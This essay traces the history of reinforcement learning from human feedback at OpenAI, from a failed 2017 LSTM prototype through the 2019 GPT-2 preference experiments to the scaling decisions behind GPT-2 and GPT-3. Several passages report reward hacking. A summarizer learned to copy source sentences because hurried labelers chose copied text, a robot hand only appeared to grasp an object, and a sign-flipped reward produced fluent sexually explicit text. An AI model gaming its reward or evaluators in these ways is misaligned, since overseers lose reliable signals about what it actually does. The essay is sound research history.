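All three proposals build on RLHF. Human judges would not have time for every debate, so Irving and colleagues planned to train a reward model to predict their verdicts. Christiano and colleagues used imitation learning on their puzzles but expected many important applications of amplification to need a learned reward. Applying RLHF to language was therefore the obvious first step, whichever proposal turned out best. Researchers could also begin by having people play the AI systems' parts. Irving described a trial in which two people who knew quantum computing debated in front of a judge who did not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued that research on the human side should not wait for better machine learning.

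### The 2017 prototype and GPT-1

The main account of the first attempt is Christiano's, from 2023. After the Atari project, he planned to finish a version of RLHF with language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who later developed GPT-1, helped him make a prototype with LSTM language models.

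A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary, stored as a fixed quantity of numbers. At each step, learned controls called gates determine how much of the old summary the network keeps and how much it adds from the new piece. The network can use earlier text only through this summary. Transformers, the design that OpenAI used for GPT-1 and its successors, can access earlier pieces of text directly. In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that some things are very hard for a network to represent without that ability.

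Christiano wrote that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up". Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published any results from it, so this account relies on his recollection. He did not say how large the models were, what text they produced, or whether the feedback came from people or from a program. The models may have been too small, or the problem may have been the LSTM design, the labels or the reinforcement learning algorithm. The Atari experiments had shown that changing the algorithm alone could make a large difference. Christiano's wording could also describe a prototype that worked a little but not well enough to justify more effort.

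In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. It completed its first RLHF project in 2019, using GPT-2. Christiano later judged that both of his plans had taken about 2.5 times as long as he had expected. If both started in mid-2017, RLHF would have taken two and a half years instead of one, and amplification nearly four years instead of 18 months. Some of the delay came from having to build a lot of infrastructure for working with large language models while other OpenAI researchers were still developing GPT-2. The late results are therefore weak evidence that smaller models could not have worked.

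GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had about 117 million parameters. Amodei told Patel that it convinced him of the promise of language models, because a little fine-tuning could adapt a next-word predictor to many other tasks. He called this "halfway to everywhere". But the journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that GPT-1 was too limited for the work on human feedback that Amodei had in mind. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Partly for this reason, Radford and Amodei went on to build larger models.

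Hao's account supports the view that Amodei thought GPT-1 too weak, but it does not establish that anyone ran RLHF on GPT-1 and saw it fail. Amodei's standard was also demanding, since labelers can choose the more cheerful of two sentences, or the more accurate of two short summaries, without having a meaningful conversation with the model that wrote them.

### How a weak model can defeat RLHF

There is a good explanation of why RLHF might fail on a weak language model, although OpenAI is not known to have tested it in 2017 or 2018. The trouble begins with the answers that labelers see. Suppose they compare four answers at a time, and only 1 in 1,000 of the model's answers is good. The chance that a set contains at least one good answer is

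1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

If 1 in 5 answers is good, the chance is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent.

These rates are invented, but they show how quickly the value of a labeler's time can change. If a project collected 5,500 such sets, the number of human comparisons used for each Atari game in 2017, about 22 would contain at least one good answer with the weaker model, and about 3,250 would with the stronger one. In the remaining sets, all four answers would be bad, and labelers would be choosing the least bad.

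Comparing two bad answers can still be useful when partial progress is visible. Labelers can prefer a grammatical sentence to a garbled one, and the policy can improve from there, much as the Enduro agent did when labelers rewarded it for nearly passing a car. But if a question asks for the year of a battle, a labeler may have no reason to prefer one wrong year to another, as with two clips of random play in Montezuma's Revenge.

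More good answers turn up during reinforcement learning, because the policy makes far more attempts. In 100,000 attempts, the weaker model would produce about 100 good answers. But the reward model has learned from only 22 sets that contained a good answer, so it may not distinguish them from bad ones.

Even with plenty of good examples, the reward model may be unable to detect what makes them good. Developers usually build it from a language model, and a weak one may not detect whether a summary contradicts its source article, though it can still learn from other features. Suppose labelers always choose the more accurate of two summaries, the more accurate one is longer 60 percent of the time, and length is the only difference the reward model can detect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it will learn to score the longer summary higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Its average loss will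 be about 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 it would get by giving each summary a 50 percent chance of being chosen. More labels of the same kind won't help, because 60 percent is already the correct figure for length. Reinforcement learning will then teach the policy to write longer summaries, whether or not they are accurate.

A preference between two summaries may depend on the meaning of every sentence, whereas choosing between two clips of Pong depends on a few things visible on the screen. The suggestion by Leike and colleagues about concepts matters here because, if a model has already learned to recognise contradictions in pretraining, it only has to learn from the comparisons that labelers dislike them.

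A weak model also produces little worth judging. If one reply is fluent but off the subject and the other is relevant but garbled, labelers may split evenly. Clearer instructions could make them agree, but they would still be comparing two bad replies. Safety researchers wanted to find out whether people could detect a subtle flaw or a persuasive falsehood, and a model that can't write a coherent paragraph rarely produces either.

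Debate has a further problem with weak models, which Irving illustrated with black swans. Alice claims that there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence if he is very capable but poor evidence if he is weak, and the judge may not be able to tell which he is. Amodei told Patel that the quality of the models had limited attempts at debate, because two models have to argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Filan still described Irving's work with language models as bringing debate closer. Researchers later trained models to debate, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

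A larger model could help with all of these problems. Developers could also begin with human demonstrations, as Ibarz and colleagues had done with Atari, so that the policy produced more good answers before anyone compared them. Another option was to choose an easier task. Irving suggested on the Future of Life Institute podcast that models too weak for a full debate might manage a shallow one, in which one system answers a question and another points to the word or phrase that looks wrong.

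## 2019: fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences

By 2019 OpenAI's safety researchers had a much better language model to work with than the LSTM networks in their 2017 prototype. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, more than six times as many as GPT-1. Christiano, Irving, Amodei and Radford also worked on the paper.

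In OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers said they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". Training on language would let developers include criteria such as "don't lie", and it was a step towards debate and amplification.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" applied RLHF to two tasks that involved continuing a story in a particular style and two that involved summarizing a text. It worked well on the stories. On the summaries, it produced a model that the researchers didn't like, even though labelers liked it very much.

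### Choosing among four outputs

Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgements for training AI systems, provided the labelers. A labeler read a passage and four possible outputs, then chose the best one. The 2017 system had shown two clips at a time. Because a passage takes a while to read, offering four outputs gets more information from each reading.

An earlier version of the project had asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. Good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed, as Christiano had predicted. Ratings also made careless work harder to catch, because if most outputs deserved a 7 or an 8, a labeler could pass the quality checks by giving only those scores.

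The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2, so it already had whatever GPT-2 had learned about language. The researchers replaced its last layer with a new one, set at random, that turned the model's internal representation of a text into a single score. They then trained it with a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −ln [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r_0) + exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3)) ]

Here r_0 to r_3 are the scores of the four outputs, and r_b is the score of the one the labeler chose. The fraction is the probability the reward model gave to that choice. The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign, and without it, reducing the loss would lower the probability of the labelers' choices.

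Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The reward model gives the outputs probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. The loss is 0.49 if the labeler picks the first output and 1.49 if the labeler picks the second, which is slightly worse than the 1.39 the model would get by giving all four the same score. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The policy and the reward model both began as copies of GPT-2, and Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network for both. That would have saved computing, and it might have kept the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. The attempts failed because the policy trained on two million outputs, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples. To train for as long, the reward model would have needed many passes over the same labels and would have begun to memorise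 them.

### PPO and the KL penalty

For the reinforcement learning step, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. Once the reward model has scored a batch of outputs, PPO compares each result with a prediction of how well the policy would do. It then makes the policy more likely to repeat the choices in outputs that did better than predicted, and less likely to repeat those in outputs that did worse.

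One batch is a small, noisy sample, so a large change based on it could ruin the policy. PPO therefore stops raising or lowering a probability once it has changed by a set proportion, commonly 20 percent. If the policy gave the word "smiled" a 10 percent chance and the sentence scored well, PPO would stop raising that chance at 12 percent until the next batch. Each GPT-2 run for stories used roughly 2,000 batches of 1,024 outputs, and each run for summaries used roughly 3,900 batches of 512.

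Thousands of small steps can still take a policy a long way from where it started. The KL penalty limits the total distance. Training maximises this reward instead of the reward model's score alone:

R = r − β ln(π/ρ)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score for an output, π is the probability the policy gives to that output, and ρ is the probability the original language model gave to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made an output 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(20), or about 0.30. The researchers had rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, so the output has to score about 0.3 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty.

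A factor of 20 can come from small changes in the probability of each token. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An output of 24 tokens becomes 20 times likelier if each token becomes about 13 percent likelier. If the policy produced strange text that was a million times less likely under the original model, the penalty would be about 1.4, and only a very high score would make up for it.

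The KL penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/ρ) over everything the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it with systems that generated music and dialogue. They included it to encourage varied output and to keep the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model had learned to score sensibly. A third reason applied to the story tasks, where labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

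For summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.03, the penalty was only 0.09 for a summary that had become twenty times likelier than under the original model. For stories, they adjusted β during training, because runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. The system raised β slightly when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The target for happy stories was 10, meaning a typical output was about 22,000 times likelier under the trained policy than under the original model, or about 1.5 times likelier per token.

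### Happier and more vivid stories

In the two story tasks, GPT-2 received a few lines from a collection of books and wrote the next 24 tokens. For one task, labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and for the other the most "vividly descriptive" one. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same collection, so it already wrote in roughly the right genre.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for each task on 5,000 comparisons and tested it on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers voting on each. Labelers preferred the trained model to the same model before this training 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did hardly any better, as labelers preferred them to the 5,000-comparison models 52 and 53 percent of the time.

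One published example begins with a group of people walking up to the counter of a police station. Before fine-tuning, the model continued with ordinary dialogue, such as one character introducing herself and her friend. In all three of the fine-tuned model's continuations, the police officer smiles. Labelers had asked only for happier scenes, and adding a smile is an easy way to make a scene happier.

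The researchers also compared human feedback with an automated reward. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, then used its output to train a model. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77 percent of the time, noticing the difference between a positive product review and a happy scene in a novel.

Unlike Pong, these tasks did not require new labels as the policy changed. A model trained only on comparisons of the original model's text did about as well as one trained on comparisons collected throughout the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that stories might have been easier because the tasks needed so little data. Radford and others had found in 2017 that a pretrained model could learn to recognise positive and negative text from very few labelled examples. DeepMind researchers had hoped for this kind of saving in labelled data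 in their 2018 proposal.

### Summaries that copied the source

For summarization, the researchers used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and posts from Reddit. Both datasets included summaries written by people. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read", the label Reddit users put before a short version of their own post. GPT-2 took up to 500 tokens as input and generated up to 75.

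These tasks used up to 60,000 comparisons each. Labelling continued while the policy trained, mostly early in the run, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels came in. The researchers also trained a supervised model to imitate the human-written summaries without reinforcement learning, and tried simply copying the first three sentences of the source.

The table gives the percentage of texts on which labelers preferred the RLHF model's summary to an alternative.

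| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 96 | 91 |
| Supervised model | 97 | 80 |
| Supervised model with RLHF added | 80 | 74 |
| Summary written by a person | 96 | 84 |
| First three sentences of the source | 45 | 40 |

GPT-2 beat human writers 96 percent of the time, which a model of its size should not have been able to do, and Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrying. It also lost to a method that uses no AI. This happened because RLHF had taught GPT-2 to copy whole sentences, and they described the resulting models as "smart copiers".

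OpenAI published figures for how much each model copied and how often its summaries were accurate. The first two columns below give the percentage of summary sentences that do not appear in the source. The last two give the number of summaries, out of 30, that the researchers judged accurate.

| Summaries from | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
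| Untrained GPT-2 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised model | 96.9 | 83.6 | 8 | 19 |
| RLHF model | 29.0 | 2.5 | 26 | 29 |
| Supervised model with RLHF added | 94.0 | 69.6 | 11 | 20 |
| People | 98.9 | 96.7 | not judged | not judged |

The RLHF model copied selectively. On news articles, it began its summary with the article's first three words 78 percent of the time, but only 1.4 percent of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". It also skipped greetings at the start of Reddit posts. But GPT-2 hardly ever copied these openings even before fine-tuning, so the researchers could not tell whether the reward model had learned anything more sophisticated than a preference for copied text.

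A copied sentence is usually true, so the RLHF model was far more accurate than the others. The supervised models paraphrased badly, often swapping people's names or joining parts of different sentences into a false one. The labelers' instructions also favoured copying. Labelers had to mark down information that did not appear in the source and, for news articles, any quotation that did not match the article word for word, but they had no instruction to mark down copying. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 copied now and then. Labelers saw that the copied text was accurate and chose it, and training made the model copy more often.

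This can't be the whole explanation, because labelers also rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work quickly and had learned to select any summary that copied the source. They could recognise a copied sentence at a glance, without the careful reading needed to check a paraphrase.

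The reward model predicted the labelers' choices well enough for the policy to satisfy them, as with the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object. But here the labelers could see exactly what the model was doing, and they approved of it. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to test a model with the same group of labelers who trained it. A high score from those labelers shows that the model has learned what they choose, which may differ from what the researchers wanted them to choose.

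### Noisy labels and a half-hour deadline

For the happy stories and the Reddit summaries, two of the researchers picked the same best output about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking at random. According to the paper's main text, researchers agreed with labelers 38 percent of the time on stories and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. An appendix gives those figures for agreement between labelers, and lists agreement between researchers and labelers as 44 percent on stories and 38 percent on summaries. The appendix seems more likely to be right, since it lists every pairing with a margin of error. If so, labelers agreed with each other on Reddit summaries more often than with the researchers, 46 percent of the time against 38, as they would if many of them used the same shortcut. The samples were small enough that the difference could be chance.

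Some of the disagreement came from the task. Labelers usually had to choose among four summaries, each of which was inaccurate, badly written, repetitive or incomplete. Even honest labelers, including the researchers, will weigh an omission against a clumsy sentence differently from one day to the next. Ziegler and colleagues thought it might be better to ask labelers to describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

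The researchers also blamed the decision to collect labels during training. The policy needed fresh judgements to continue training, so Scale AI typically had about 30 minutes to return them. Scale usually checked its labelers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed. These used outputs from the original model, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed. By the time the system identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

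Running the labelling, reward model and policy together also made the software fragile. A fault in one would break the whole system, and the researchers often had to separate the parts again to find it. Yet labelling during training did seem to help with summaries. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained this way to one trained only on labels for the original model's text 71 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 64 percent according to its table of results.

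The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because results varied considerably between runs and training with human labels was too expensive to repeat many times. In one comparison, a Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat a model trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time, which probably reflects this variation rather than any harm from the extra labels. Ziegler and colleagues planned to work in batches in future, collecting many labels with time to check them, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model fixed, and then starting again with the new policy's outputs.

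### The reversed reward

In the project's best-known incident, someone reorganising the code for the story tasks introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. As a result, the policy was trained to produce whatever labelers would like least.

This would usually have produced gibberish. If a bug reverses the whole of R, it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, and the two reversals cancelled out. In effect, the policy was maximising

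−r − β ln(π/ρ),

which rewards the worst possible text, provided that it is still fluent.

The instructions for happy stories told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Because a bug had reversed the sign of the reward, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening lines were. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a control like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeler who saw the text halt the run.

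Ziegler and colleagues found it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The reward model had learned clearly what labelers objected to, so the reversed reward steered GPT-2 toward exactly that, while the penalty kept the text readable. An ordinary programming mistake can therefore do more damage in a system that accurately models what people dislike than in one that doesn't.

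### How much of this was due to model size

The researchers reported results with human labels only for the 774-million-parameter model, so those experiments don't directly show the effect of model size. But they also ran a controlled test on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1.

In this test, the classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the labelers and always selected the continuation it rated most positive. The researchers could then measure whether RLHF raised the classifier's rating, and compare the result with a policy trained directly on that rating. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the small model did nearly as well as the directly trained policy. Early in training, the reward model sometimes sped up learning, as it had with the simulated robots in 2017.

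Because the true reward was known, the researchers could also estimate the best result that any policy could achieve. For a given β, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to

ρ × exp(r/β).

With β at 0.1, if two outputs were originally equally likely and one scores 0.30 higher, the ideal policy makes that one about 20 times more likely. The small model was still well short of this ideal after two million practice outputs, the length of the main experiments. Longer training closed most of the gap, so stopping early caused most of it.

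The optimization therefore worked on a model about as small as GPT-1. This is evidence against the general claim that RLHF fails on small language models, though it does not explain what went wrong with the 2017 prototype, which used a different kind of network. The experiment also tested the easiest case, because a pretrained model can recognise cheerful text without much help, partial progress is visible in almost any pair of continuations, and the simulated labeler was perfectly consistent.

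Others have repeated the small-model work with similar results. OpenAI released code that ran only the 124-million-parameter model, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reimplemented it and reported learning curves on the style tasks that closely matched the originals. With the released code, people outside OpenAI could also try the method on their own tasks, including poetry.

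For summaries, the quality of the language model mattered more. GPT-2 without fine-tuning wrote an accurate summary only 6 times in 30, so labelers had few good paraphrases to choose from, and copying was the safe choice. Adding RLHF to the supervised model raised the number of accurate summaries from 8 to 11 on Reddit posts and from 19 to 20 on news, but these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Labelers may have overlooked false statements, or the reward model may have been unable to detect them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

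In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues, working at the same time as the OpenAI team, trained a reward model on ratings that another group had already collected for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. When the model used BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, to turn text into numbers, its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. With two simpler networks, which started with pretrained information about individual words only, the correlation was 0.32 and 0.35. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.30 at most.

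They then used the BERT version to train two existing summarization systems, neither of which had a large pretrained language model as its policy. One only selected sentences from the article. Five readers gave its summaries an average of 2.52 out of 3 on 30 articles, against 2.27 for the better of two rival systems. The other selected sentences and then rewrote them. On 20 articles, readers preferred the version trained on the learned reward 75 percent of the time and the version trained on ROUGE 15 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning trained only the sentence selector, and the rewriting still introduced errors. In an article about two boxers, Pacquiao had promised to be on time after Mayweather was late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

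Böhm and colleagues ran small evaluations, but they got useful results from 2,500 ratings, far fewer labels than OpenAI had used. Their work suggests that a reward model benefits greatly from pretraining, and that a modest policy can improve its summaries if it doesn't have to write them. Larger models help with the writing. When *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced OpenAI's next summarization project, in which OpenAI fixed its labelling, the gains from RLHF grew with model size.

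A larger model would probably not have fixed the 2019 summaries. Ziegler and colleagues believed the limiting factor was data quality. The best evidence comes from a comparison that involved no language model, in which labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary 97 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 89 percent on news articles. These labelers would therefore have preferred a model that copied to one that wrote as well as a person.

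## Why safety researchers helped to scale up language models, 2018 to 2020

While Ziegler and colleagues were struggling with their labels in 2019, OpenAI was planning GPT-3, a language model more than 200 times as large as the one they had fine-tuned. Several people worked on both projects. Amodei had overseen the early RLHF research and was also among the strongest advocates of larger models. He and some of his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, and they have since said that OpenAI scaled up its language models to do RLHF on them.

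The strongest version of this claim comes from *Building Anthropic* (2024), a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders. One of them calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up" and explains that the models "weren't smart enough" for it. The speaker is almost certainly Amodei, because a machine-made transcript labels this voice with the same letter as the person who remembers writing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at Google. However, the transcript mixes up some of the other voices.

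Other founders gave other reasons. Just before this remark, one of them recalls a worry that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values or being able to communicate with people. They liked language models because these would have to learn much of what people know but leave unsaid. Just after the remark, a speaker who appears to be Chris Olah, one of Amodei's co-authors in 2016, says the safety team worked on scaling partly to forecast AI trends, so that people would take safety seriously. All three reasons come up within about half a minute, so "the whole reason" is an exaggeration by the founders' own account.

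Amodei had given a different account earlier, in an interview with Fortune (2023). He said that a group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep getting better with more computing power, almost without end, and that scale alone would not be enough. In that account, the group expected scale to improve models whether or not anyone did RLHF, whereas in the later conversation scale was a means to RLHF.

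Anthropic's founders also have a stake in how people remember this period. Amodei told Patel that the founders had thought of themselves as good at scaling models and at doing safety work on top of them. A history in which safety was always the reason for scaling suits such a company, so statements from before Anthropic existed deserve more weight.

### Who wanted GPT-2

Radford seems to have started experimenting with transformers out of ordinary curiosity about a new design. Erin Neil writes in The New Yorker that he began in 2017, soon after researchers at Google invented the design and used it for translation. Radford instead trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, and this work led to GPT-1.

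Amodei's belief in scale also predates GPT-1. He told Patel that it formed gradually between 2014 and 2017, beginning at the Chinese technology company Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition. Results improved very consistently as he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data. At first he assumed that this was specific to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI started, he met Ilya Sutskever, its future chief scientist, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei later saw the same pattern in OpenAI's work on robotics and on the video game Dota 2. He would probably have wanted bigger language models even if no one had invented RLHF.

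The best evidence that RLHF was a reason for scaling comes from Hao's *Empire of AI*. Amodei told her in 2019, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with." He was still at OpenAI, so he can't have been defending Anthropic, although Hao did not publish the remark in the book until 2025. By her account, Radford collected a larger and more varied set of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of increasingly large models, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. If so, safety researchers who wanted to use human feedback did a good part of the scaling themselves.

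OpenAI presented GPT-2 to the public mainly as an advance in capability. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model that wrote coherent paragraphs and could do some translation, summarization and question answering without being trained for those tasks. The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), lists Radford, Amodei and Sutskever among its six authors, but not Christiano or Irving, who were leading the attempt to apply RLHF to language. Christiano remembers building tools for large models while other researchers were still developing GPT-2, which also suggests that these were two projects that helped each other.

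Amodei's claim that the models "weren't smart enough" also needs some qualification. It makes sense for the kind of RLHF he had described to Hao, in which a model would discuss human values with the people judging it, because GPT-1 could not do that. It does not make sense for RLHF in general, because Ziegler and colleagues found that RLHF could make a model with 124 million parameters write more cheerful text when a classifier supplied the feedback.

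### What the scaling laws measured

Earlier work by one of Amodei's teams is evidence of the forecasting motive. The team had studied how quickly the AI field was increasing its use of computing power, a trend that Hao says OpenAI called "OpenAI's Law". In *The Next Word*, a New Yorker article about GPT-2, Seabrook (2019) put the increase from 2012 to 2018 at 300,000-fold. The obvious next question was what AI systems would be able to do with that much more computing power.

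Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, led the work that answered it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei and Radford, trained transformers of many sizes, from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured how well each one predicted text that it had not seen. When data and training time were plentiful, the results fitted a simple formula:

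L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary. L is the average loss per token. It is the same logarithmic measure used for a reward model, applied to the probability the language model gave the token that actually came next. Doubling N multiplies L by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5 percent.

These 5 percent cuts add up. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3, which means the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 10 percent. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, it gives a loss of 1.6 and a typical probability of about 20 percent. The figures for the larger model are extrapolations, because it is more than 100 times larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues trained for the study.

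They found similar formulas for the amount of training data and the amount of computing. The exact shape of the network, such as how many layers it had, made little difference within broad limits. They also concluded that most of a larger computing budget should go on a bigger model. With ten times the computing, a developer should make the model about five times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in 2022, finding that data should grow as fast as model size, but in 2020 the published evidence favoured very large models.

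Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTM networks and found that they predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later tokens because they made poor use of distant text. If the LSTM design held back the failed prototype of 2017, more parameters would not have fully solved the problem.

The scaling laws predicted a model's average loss, but not when it would be good enough for RLHF. Amodei told Patel that particular abilities are much harder to predict than loss. When he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, abilities such as arithmetic sometimes appeared abruptly. But the probability a model gave to the right answer might have been climbing for a long time, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, before the model got the sum right.

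Smooth progress could also look sudden with human feedback. If the share of good answers rises smoothly from one in 100,000 to one in ten as models grow, labelers will see almost no change at first and then a large improvement over a fairly small range of model sizes. To find that range, OpenAI would have had to train larger models and try RLHF on them, because no one could have worked it out from a graph of loss.

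Amodei also doubted that scale alone would produce good values. He told Patel that a pretrained model's "job is facts not values", and nothing in pretraining determines what the model should do. This is a stronger reason to add something like RLHF to a large model than to make the model larger.

The desire to forecast progress explains the scaling-laws paper better than it explains GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced 11 months earlier, and it explains only part of GPT-3. Forecasters need models of many sizes, but Kaplan and colleagues found a clear trend without training anything larger than GPT-2. Still, training a much larger model was the natural way to test the forecast and make it more convincing. In a second interview with Patel, in 2026, Amodei said that the overall pace of progress had been roughly what he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted "the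 specific direction of code".

### Why OpenAI built GPT-3

Human feedback plays a much smaller part in Hao's account of GPT-3. Many people at OpenAI had doubted that language alone could lead very far, but GPT-2 made them reconsider. The robotics team was making slow and costly progress because its mechanical hand kept developing faults. Amodei began to think that larger language models might be the fastest path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, though he thought scale alone probably wouldn't be enough.

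OpenAI had also feared malicious uses of GPT-2 and at first withheld the full model. Amodei told Seabrook that a piece of writing was no longer "a certificate" that a human was involved. A larger model would make the problem worse. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should nonetheless scale up as fast as possible and not release the result immediately. The further ahead OpenAI was, the longer it could work on a model before anyone else had an equivalent.

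This safety argument does not depend on RLHF. It favours the largest possible jump, because a model only slightly better than GPT-2 would have given OpenAI only a small lead. Some colleagues wanted to increase the size gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted on the larger step, and OpenAI's leaders supported him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to find out how far transformers would scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, by then its chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

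Sutskever had said much the same in public. "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things," he told Seabrook about GPT-2 in the summer of 2019. This is evidence from the time, but optimism about scale was also part of OpenAI's pitch to investors. The company had become a limited partnership in March to attract them, and it expected to spend billions of dollars in the coming years.

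Microsoft supplied the money. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last person there who needed convincing. Neither the Dota 2 project nor the robotic hand had impressed him, and he wanted a system that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which changed his mind just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested a billion dollars that July, which, according to The New Yorker, allowed OpenAI to create a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3, when researchers had until then considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen.

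A language model that could answer Gates's questions was useful for raising money. Hao had already described the pressure to raise money in a profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in early 2020, based on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. A forum post, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* feature, quotes her conclusion that competitiveness and a growing need for funding had eroded the company's founding ideals. Many of her sources asked for anonymity, so readers can't judge how much they knew about decisions on particular models.

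Christiano remembered another argument from OpenAI's early years, about what its staff called a "hardware overhang". If AI developers held back while chips kept improving, someone could later put a huge amount of unused computing power to work, and AI would advance too suddenly for society to adjust. Scaling up early would use some of that power sooner and make progress more gradual. This is a safety argument for building large models that doesn't depend on RLHF. But early scaling also raises demand for chips, which encourages manufacturers to make more of them, so it may not leave less computing power for later.

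RLHF explains why safety researchers helped build GPT-2 better than it explains why they helped build GPT-3. In 2018 Amodei clearly needed a stronger model than GPT-1 for RLHF. By late 2019 the researchers applying RLHF to GPT-2 thought their main problem was bad labels, which a larger model would not have fixed.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a larger model, GPT-3, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. In a sense this reduced the need for fine-tuning of any kind, including RLHF. The paper did not present GPT-3 as a tool for human feedback.

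Amodei later told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3, he felt it had captured the essence of language, and he wondered whether developers would now do better to add reinforcement learning than to keep scaling. He considered doing as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. This suggests he saw a large pretrained model as a foundation for reinforcement learning. But he was talking about reinforcement learning in general, and he added that scaling turned out to have further to go than he had expected.

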